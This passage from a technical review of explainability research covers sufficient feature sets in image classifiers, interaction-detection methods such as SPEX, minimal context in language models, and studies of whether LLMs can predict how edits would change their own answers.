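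This better agreement doesn't contradict the near-zero sufficiency on German-Credit and the hospital data. Mothilal and colleagues measured whether fixing a feature stops a search from finding any change that flips the prediction, while Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often a feature's value can bring about a prediction. The second measure is much closer to the average effect that SHAP estimates, so better agreement is unsurprising. Chowdhury and colleagues also judged each ranking by the features' average necessity and sufficiency across the dataset. If a feature mattered at one site but rarely elsewhere, ranking it first there would count against LIME or SHAP even if that ranking were correct.

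## Joint and alternative evidence in trained networks

How much additive scores leave out in practice depends on how often a trained network's prediction requires several features together and how often any one of several features is enough.

### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for alternative sufficient sets in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, as the classifier. They divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and replaced the removed patches with zeros. A set was sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the full image's probability for the predicted class, so τ varied between images.

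There are too many sets of patches to test them all. Their beam search starts with the single patches that score highest on a heatmap, which scores each region's importance. It extends each set by one patch, trying each of the 15 best-scoring patches not yet in it, then runs the network on every extended set and keeps the best few for the next round. For about 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. Adding patches in order of their heatmap scores found such a set for only about half of the photographs.

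The search found an average of 1.87 sets per image when no two sets could share a patch, and 4.51 when two sets could share one. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which 79% of images had a single set without sharing and 59% had a single set with it. The breakdown implies an average of only about 1.2 or 1.3 sets without sharing. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same group, reports that about 30% of images had several sets when one shared patch was allowed, which fits the breakdown. Wider searches found more sets, so all these counts are lower limits. Alternatives seem common in this network, but the search found only one set for most images.

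Shitole and colleagues display the sets in a structured attention graph. The graph has three sufficient sets at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The sets below each one show what remains after deleting one patch, then another, and each is labelled with the network's probability for the class. Branches end when the probability falls below 40%. Like the example model's rule, "*a* and *b*, or *c*", the graph lists alternatives that may each combine several patches.

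One graph shows why VGG classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart. A fence looked like the side of a cart, and the probability of "shopping cart" was 52% with only the fence visible. Adding the fence's reflection raised it to 83%, although the reflection alone was not enough to produce that classification.

### Whether the graph helps people

To test the graphs, Shitole and colleagues showed 60 engineering students ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions. The students had to pick the version for which the network would give the original class a higher probability. They answered once without an explanation and once with either a graph or one of two kinds of heatmap. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that graphs raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Both heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly, to 54% and 53%, where guessing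 would give 50%.

The test favored the graphs in two ways. First, it used images with several sufficient sets, for which a single heatmap is least adequate. Second, students could look up part of the answer instead of working it out from an understanding of the network, because a graph shows the network's actual output for many partly covered versions of the same photograph, and clicking on an answer highlighted the versions most like it.

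Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs. Scores fell significantly when students could not click, and also when they saw only the three sufficient sets at the top. These three sets resemble a list of anchors, so it apparently helps to know which sets are sufficient, but it helps more to know what happens when part of a set is removed. The retrospective also reports that an early version without highlighting did not improve accuracy, even though people spent 140% more time on each question than with no explanation. The final version still took 70% longer than heatmaps.

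### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the same kind of search to compare 13 image classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They filled the removed patches with the matching areas of a blurred copy of the image. For each sufficient set, they deleted patches one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that kept at least half of the full image's probability.

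This count helps distinguish a strict "and" from a sum. Suppose a set of eight patches keeps exactly 90% of the probability. If the patches contribute equally and independently, removing three leaves 56% and removing four leaves 45%. There are 92 ways to remove one, two or three patches, so 92 smaller subsets pass. If the network needs all eight patches together, no smaller subset passes.

| Network | Sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller parts that keep half |
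|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C2 (convolutional, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with features of transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call networks with many such parts "compositional", because their confidence builds up from several patches and falls gradually. They call a network "disjunctive" if any one of several small groups of patches is enough. Most of the convolutional networks were disjunctive, and so were transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network. Ordinary transformers were compositional. ConvNeXt had features of both types, with many small sets and a great many parts that kept half the probability.

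On this measure, "compositional" means that patches contribute largely independently, although the word might suggest that they interact. Jiang and colleagues compare the behaviour of compositional networks to a linear sum and that of disjunctive ones to logical "and" and "or". Additive scores should therefore lose less information about the transformers in this study than about the older convolutional networks.

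To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and Swin with one design element changed at a time. Letting each layer combine information from a smaller area reduced the number of parts by about 40%. Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation had a larger effect, reducing the number by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. Both methods rescale a network's internal values, but layer normalisation rescales all the channels (sets of internal values that each respond to some pattern) together, while batch normalisation rescales each one separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few strong channels can dominate a prediction when the network does not rescale them together.

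The averages in the table call for some caution. A set of eight patches has only 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so nine such sets have fewer than 2,300 in total, yet the average for Swin-T is 7,268. Unless the method counted some subsets repeatedly, images with unusually large sets must account for much of that figure. The normalisation result for ConvNeXt is more convincing, because both versions had 9.3 sets per image with about 6.5 patches each. Jiang and colleagues stress that these are trends across thousands of images, and that any of the networks can show either pattern on a given image.

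In a separate test, they gradually revealed an image to one network using another network's heatmap. Regions that mattered to the older convolutional networks generally worked for all the others, but regions chosen for ConvNeXt worked less well for the older networks. Among the newer networks, the probability averaged over the gradual reveal was around 0.8 of its maximum. Evidence in whole regions therefore seems to transfer between networks much better than the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found with SIS.

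### Finding interactions among a thousand features

For inputs of hundreds of words, *SPEX* (2025) avoids testing every group of features by assuming that few interactions matter and that each involves few features. It writes the value function as

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T),$$

where the term for a set *T* changes sign whenever one of its features is added or removed. For two features, the terms are:

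| Model | Constant | *a* | *b* | *a* and *b* together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| *a* or *b* | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The terms for single features are identical, as with additive scores, while the sign of the pair's term tells the two models apart.

SPEX finds the large terms without testing every set:

1. It runs the model on 256 masked copies of the input, arranged so that a calculation on the outputs sorts all the terms into 256 groups and gives the total of each group. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one of them.
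2. It repeats this after switching a chosen selection of features from kept to masked or back. A term's total changes sign only if the selection includes an odd number of its features, so the pattern of signs over many selections identifies the features in the term.
3. It takes the selections from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. To identify a term with up to five features, this takes about $5\log_2 n$ selections instead of *n*.
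4. It does all this with three different arrangements of masks. Once it has identified a term, it subtracts the term from the other totals, which may reveal another one.

This takes 20,000 to 25,000 runs with 100 features and only about 50% more with 1,000 features, even though 1,000 features can form more than 8 trillion sets of five.

The main test measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output on new, randomly masked inputs. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX did up to 20% better than additive methods. It was also better at choosing which features to remove from the full input to change the output most. In the phrase "never fails to impress", additive methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX attributed the positive effect to the pair.

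Some of the interactions were redundancies. When a vision-language model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, different parts of the dog had a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects, because each could partly stand in for the others. In the same description, patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

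*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also using the fact that when a large group of features interacts, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from one of the strongest interactions were themselves among the strongest. Boosted trees learn such patterns efficiently, so the method trains them to imitate the language model on randomly masked inputs and then reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

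Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a method that fits one coefficient per feature and sets many to zero. If those percentages are relative gains, LASSO achieved at least 80% of ProxySPEX's accuracy without modeling interactions. LASSO is a fairer comparison than SHAP, whose scores did worse in this test than always predicting the average output. With extra runs, LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve.

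"Few runs" is also relative, since the experiments used up to $8n\log_2 n$ masked inputs, or nearly 28,000 for a text of 400 words. With that many runs, SPEX outperformed LASSO at picking influential features only on film reviews.

### What random masking can miss

Other work supports the assumption that few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies how further training on example answers changes language models, also found that a small fraction of interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero.

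But these methods mask inputs in a way that makes long combinations hard to detect. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when ten particular words are all present. A random mask that keeps each word half the time keeps all ten only once in 1,024 cases. The "and" of the ten words splits into 1,024 terms of equal size, about 0.001 each, which are easy to mistake for noise. The SIS search would still find all ten words, because it starts from the full text. So the evidence that interactions involve few features applies mostly to inputs with half their words missing.

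The regularity behind ProxySPEX also doesn't show whether "and" or "or" interactions are more common, because both have it. In each, the single-feature terms are as large as the pair's. A model that checks whether *a* equals *b* lacks the regularity because its single-feature terms are zero, and ProxySPEX did worse on functions like this in simulations.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the interactions in the trees may not be those of the original model. Its method, ProxySHAP, splits the result into two parts. With *g* for the trees' imitation of *v*, and $\phi_T$ for the interaction score of a set *T*,

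$$\phi_T(v) = \phi_T(g) + \phi_T(v - g).$$

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second, a correction, from the masked inputs it has already used. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best earlier methods. The correction reliably improved scores for single features, but for interactions it could add more noise than it removed. The paper recommends the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Without it, the method can handle more than 1,000 features, but the scores then describe the trees, so their accuracy depends on how well the trees imitate the network.

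Predicting masked outputs accurately doesn't prove that a particular interaction is real. SPEX matched human annotations well on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked relevant text but not how the pieces combine. The match therefore shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, which a good additive method could also find.

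Editing the input is a more direct test. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was given an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true, it wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction between these, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that SHAP's explanation was incomplete. Showing that all four words matter jointly would also require replacing "pulling" and "lever" while keeping "trolley".

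### Choosing which set to show

When there are many sufficient sets, someone has to choose which to show. An image with 49 patches can have up to about 63 trillion minimal sufficient sets, even though no minimal set can contain another. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that finding another set is, in the worst case, as hard as finding the first.

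They also describe a ResNet50 network that classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". Two of the sufficient sets included part of the racket, but a third showed only part of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident when given that one (0.25, against about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have had no reason to doubt the network.

These probabilities are low because Chockler and colleagues require only that the original class remain the most likely. They criticise the threshold used by Shitole and colleagues, which can accept a set even when another class has become more likely. For example, if the original class has a probability of 0.30 on the full image, a set needs only 0.27. This is a flaw when predictions are uncertain, but the rule used by Chockler and colleagues can accept a set that makes the original class only slightly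 more likely than the others. A rule could require both the same top class and a minimum probability. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* adds such a minimum to one of its definitions.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, find one set of pixels per image by ranking the pixels by causal responsibility and adding them in that order until the network predicts the original class again. A pixel has higher responsibility if fewer other pixels have to change with it to alter the prediction. They compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average set covered 5% to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt and EVA, a family of large transformers, but 23% to 25% for the older Inception networks. For one photograph of a seashell, ResNet152 and another network used regions that did not overlap.

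These figures depend heavily on the method. Carter and colleagues needed only 9% of the pixels for Inception v3, even though they required a confidence of 0.9, while Kelly and colleagues needed 24% just to keep the same top class. The two studies used different photographs, but the gap suggests that sets described as minimal can be far from the smallest. Kelly and colleagues also found that misclassified photographs had larger sets than correctly classified ones in all 15 networks, whereas Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. So set size is not a dependable sign of misclassification unless someone has checked how the two are related for the same search method and threshold.

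Responsibility favours the evidence that has the most influence on the prediction, which suits a reader who wants one typical explanation. An auditor may be more interested in unusual evidence, such as the player's shorts. Choosing sets that overlap as little as possible, as in the attention graphs, makes such evidence easier to find but, as with SIS, can hide a feature that most of the sets share. Reporting how many of the known sets contain each feature would help, as long as the reader also sees the sets.

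It is still uncertain how often a single set misleads people. The user study compared attention graphs with heatmaps and with groups of three sets, but not with one set. For more than half of the ImageNet photographs, the search found only one set anyway. The tennis player example shows that leaving out other sets can matter, so anyone who presents a single set should at least state whether they searched for others.

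## Sufficient context and self-written edits in language models

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so explaining its output first requires choosing which prediction to explain. This can be the next token, with $f(x)$ as that token's probability, or a short answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, or a label such as "positive". Longer responses vary between runs for the same prompt, so researchers pick a behaviour and measure how often it occurs.

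In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated which numbers the function can return in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*. Comparing a single response to each version would have missed the effect about one time in six. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that one run is not definitive evidence of whether a language model's explanation is faithful.

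Language models also offer a new source of explanations, because people can simply ask the model what would have changed its answer.

### How much of the preceding text is enough

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how far back a model has to look to predict the next token. Let *s* be a text, *t* the token that actually follows it, and $s_{[-\ell:]}$ the last ℓ tokens of *s*. The minimal context length is

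$$\text{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\bigl\{\ell : \text{the top prediction from } s_{[-\ell:]} \text{ is } t, \text{ and } p_1 - p_2 \geq 0.2\bigr\},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. The gap of 0.2 plays the part of the threshold τ.

They ran three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on news, Wikipedia articles and stories of up to 1,000 tokens, and on government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They kept only the cases where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the whole text. They then gave it only the last 32 tokens and added earlier ones, 16 or 64 at a time, until the prediction met the definition. They removed the earlier tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

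That share applies to tokens the model predicted fairly easily. Tokens that depend on distant text are probably harder to predict, so the filter likely removed a larger fraction of them than of other tokens.

The search for a minimal context tests only unbroken endings of the text, so it finds a restricted kind of sufficient set. A text of 7,000 tokens has 7,000 endings but $2^{7000}$ subsets. Suppose a report names a minister on its first page and again on its last. The first mention and the final sentence might be enough to predict the name's second appearance, but the shortest sufficient ending stretches back to the first page. So a long minimal context doesn't mean that the prediction needs much text, and a short one doesn't show which of its tokens matter or whether they interact. Interaction searches such as SPEX do test scattered subsets, but they need thousands of runs per text. The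 minimal-context search also stops at the first sufficient ending, although a slightly longer one might fail, since adding features can undo sufficiency under masking.

The result also depends on what has to stay the same. Vakilian and colleagues' second measure requires the short ending to give nearly the same probabilities as the full text. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions *p* and *p′*,

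$$\text{JSD}(p, p') = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, q)}, \qquad q = \tfrac12(p + p'),$$

and accepts an ending if the distance is at most 0.2 or, in a stricter version, 0.1. For example, suppose the full text gives the right token a probability of 0.95 and a single rival 0.05, while the last 32 tokens give them 0.6 and 0.4. The short ending passes the first test, because the gap is 0.2, but the distance is 0.31, so it fails both versions of the second.

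With a limit of 0.2, most texts still needed only a short ending, though the pattern was weaker. With a limit of 0.1, the lengths were spread much more evenly, and many of the shorter texts needed either very little context or almost all of it. Tightening the limit makes no difference under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token, because the distance is then either zero or its maximum.

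In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured the necessity and sufficiency of tokens throughout a model's written reasoning. For necessity, they set a token's internal states to zero and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. For sufficiency, they copied the token's original states into a run that had the question but no reasoning, and recorded how far the probability rose. Across 100 solutions to maths problems by Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from 2024, the rankings of tokens by necessity and by sufficiency were almost unrelated, with a mean correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens in each ranking overlapped by 0.28. If that is the share of one top group that also appears in the other, chance would give 0.30.

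Sufficient and necessary features also differed in the brain scans with several areas of bleeding, but in the language model the measures may explain part of the difference. Both measures change the network's internal states in ways that no real text would. They also score one token at a time, so if two tokens are sufficient only together, both may look insufficient.

### Asking a model to flip its own answer

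MiCE and iFlip use one model to write edits that flip the prediction of another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) instead had a model explain itself and used the model's own later answers as the test. Whether its explanations passed depended heavily on the model and the dataset. For edits, the test has three steps:

1. The model classifies an input.
2. It rewrites the input, changing as little as possible, so that its own answer would be different.
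3. It classifies the rewritten input in a fresh context, where it can't see its first answer or the instruction to change it.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using film reviews and a yes-or-no version of SNLI. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family. The size of an edit is its edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The last column gives the share of changes inside passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

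| Task | Model | Answers flipped | Size of edit | Changes on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 1B | 3.0% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| | Llama 70B | 82.4% | 11.7% | 43.9% |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 39.1% | 28.5% |
| | Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 22.0% | 54.3% |
| SNLI | Llama 1B | 22.4% | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| | Llama 70B | 87.2% | 21.9% | 48.5% |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 52.8% | 24.2% | 32.1% |
| | Qwen 72B | 93.7% | 23.1% | 49.3% |

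On average, a model with twice as many parameters flipped about 12 percentage points more of its answers. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own predictions.

The flip rates alone don't establish that. In the paper's illustration, a model rewrites a review to call a film engaging and enjoyable instead of dull and predictable. Almost any competent classifier would change its answer in response, so making this edit requires knowing what a positive review looks like but nothing particular about the model itself. The low rates are ambiguous too. Llama 1B changed half the text and still flipped only 3% of its answers on film reviews, but a model this small may give nearly every review the same label, in which case hardly any edit could succeed.

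The overlap with marked evidence is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of each text people had marked, because random changes would sometimes fall in the marked passages.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a version in which the model first lists the words that caused its answer and then changes only those. This version gave the smallest edits in 15 of 20 comparisons and the best overlap with marked evidence, also in 15. They report that it made the edits less faithful, but their figures are more mixed. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the flip rate was 62.9% with the list and 61.8% without it. The rate was highest, at 65.4%, when the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its original answer. The list did lower the flip rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, which suggests that the words a model lists as causes are not always the ones its answer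 depends on.

### When the smallest edit is known

Nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip a model's answer about a film review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked for a prediction on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so they could find the nearest input with the opposite answer. Two similar tables covered house prices and heart disease.

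They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range and averaging over the features. In the housing table, for example, one extra bedroom is a quarter of the bedroom range, and averaging over the four features gives a distance of 1/16. An edit's excess distance is how much further it goes than the smallest edit that would have worked.

Without an instruction to keep the change small, the seven models made edits that nearly all flipped the answer but were far too large. Edits by o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, always flipped the answer, with an average excess of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of its edits to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the table, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Across all models and tables, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

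When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income table, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. About 40% of o3's edits worked, and those had an average excess of only 0.01 to 0.02. This low excess overstates how well o3 did, because a tiny edit works mainly when the input is already close to the boundary. Over all the tables, 14.9% of edits were the smallest possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

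The models in Kalyvas and colleagues' study were also told to make minimal changes, yet the larger ones usually succeeded, probably because small changes to a text can have large effects. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" alters one word but moves the review well past the boundary, as o3's largest house did. But edits to a table have to stop at the exact age or floor area where the model's answer changes, and a model can't work out where that is from general knowledge about incomes and houses.

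All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, and reasoning before answering didn't seem to help.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor editing

An edit may fail because the model cannot predict how it would answer the edited input, or because it can predict this but cannot find or write a suitable edit. The model's answers may also be so unstable that there is no fixed boundary between them to find.

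Mayne and colleagues checked some of these possibilities separately. To test stability, they had Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income task with 50 differently worded prompts. Its answers varied only near the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed with every wording. To test whether the models could compare distances, they asked them which of four houses was closest to a given one. Three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, while the other four scored between 58% and 72%.

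Editing a table requires no writing skill, so the reasoning models' most likely weakness is self-knowledge. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often referred to the boundary of some other model. Prompting it to make such predictions raised the share of successful edits only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers noticed that these self-predictions were often wrong but did not measure how often.

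A control without the editing step would separate the two explanations more directly. Someone else prepares a set of edits, and the model only predicts whether each would change its answer. If it predicts well but fails with its own edits, the difficulty is in writing them. If it also does badly on the prepared edits, it can't reliably predict its own answers.

The opposite control supplies the missing knowledge by letting the model submit each draft to a fresh copy of itself and see the answer before revising. If its edits then succeed, it already had the necessary editing skill. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to reduce bias and sycophancy. Models were very poor at estimating what they would have decided under other circumstances, so the method lets them query a copy of themselves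 whose prompt describes those circumstances.

Successful self-predictions also need a control, because a model may succeed by using clues in the input that anyone could use. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. For edits, the equivalent control is to give a second model the same input and ask it the same question about the first model. If the second model does equally well, the first has shown no special knowledge of itself.

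### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues combined prepared edits with a second model. They added a hint, such as "The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's answer with and without it. They trained a model on about 12,600 examples to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would be without it. They counted a response as correct only if both parts were right.

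| Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in two thirds of the test cases, but before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. After training, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, even though both had learned from the same data. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

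A model may do better on the second half of the task, saying what it would answer without the hint, simply because it can ignore the hint and answer the question. Its answer will naturally match its own earlier answer more often than another model's would. Singh and colleagues make the similar point that a model predicting itself by simulating its own response uses something an outsider lacks, but need not have any representation of how it works. This shortcut is less helpful for saying whether the answer would change at all. On a score that gives changed and unchanged cases equal weight, Qwen still explained itself much better than Llama explained Qwen (87.0 against 70.5), but Llama's advantage in explaining itself was small (74.2 against 71.3).

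Other researchers have disputed the general claim. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself.

Training also changes the model, so the examples soon describe an earlier version of it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this matters less than one might expect. They trained Qwen3 8B to explain its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour, but some changes happened anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hinted questions, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour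 better. This pattern would be expected from a model that works out its current answer before explaining it, but not from one that had only memorised its training labels.

In these experiments, researchers choose one part of the prompt in advance, such as a planted hint, and remove or change it. This tests whether that part is a flip set, but doesn't require the model to find one. Karvonen and colleagues used more varied edits. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, guessed at causes and tested each guess by editing the prompt, as in the randomNum example. A claim that an edit matters counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15.

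Training on tens of thousands of these claims greatly improved Qwen3 8B's and Qwen3.5 397B's predictions about themselves. The training also carried over to planted hints. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement. Before training, Qwen3 8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't.

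But Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in self-explanation. After training on the same claims, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic, did about as well as the trained models with no training on the claims and only the prompt and response to go on. So on ordinary prompts, another model could probably have worked out most of what these models learned about themselves.

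Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data when the edits are this varied. The length of the response may matter too. In the hint experiment, the model's answer was one letter, which it could work out again in a single step, but a model can't regenerate several paragraphs before answering yes or no.

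Predicting the effect of a proposed edit is also easier than explaining a behaviour without being told where to look. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to name the causes of their behaviour and the edits that would demonstrate them, then gave these explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better results for models that explained their classifications of tabular data without special training. Their explanations raised other models' accuracy at predicting them by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the best corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A plausible explanation is more likely to name the right cause when the input is a table row with only a few relevant features than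 when it is a long prompt.
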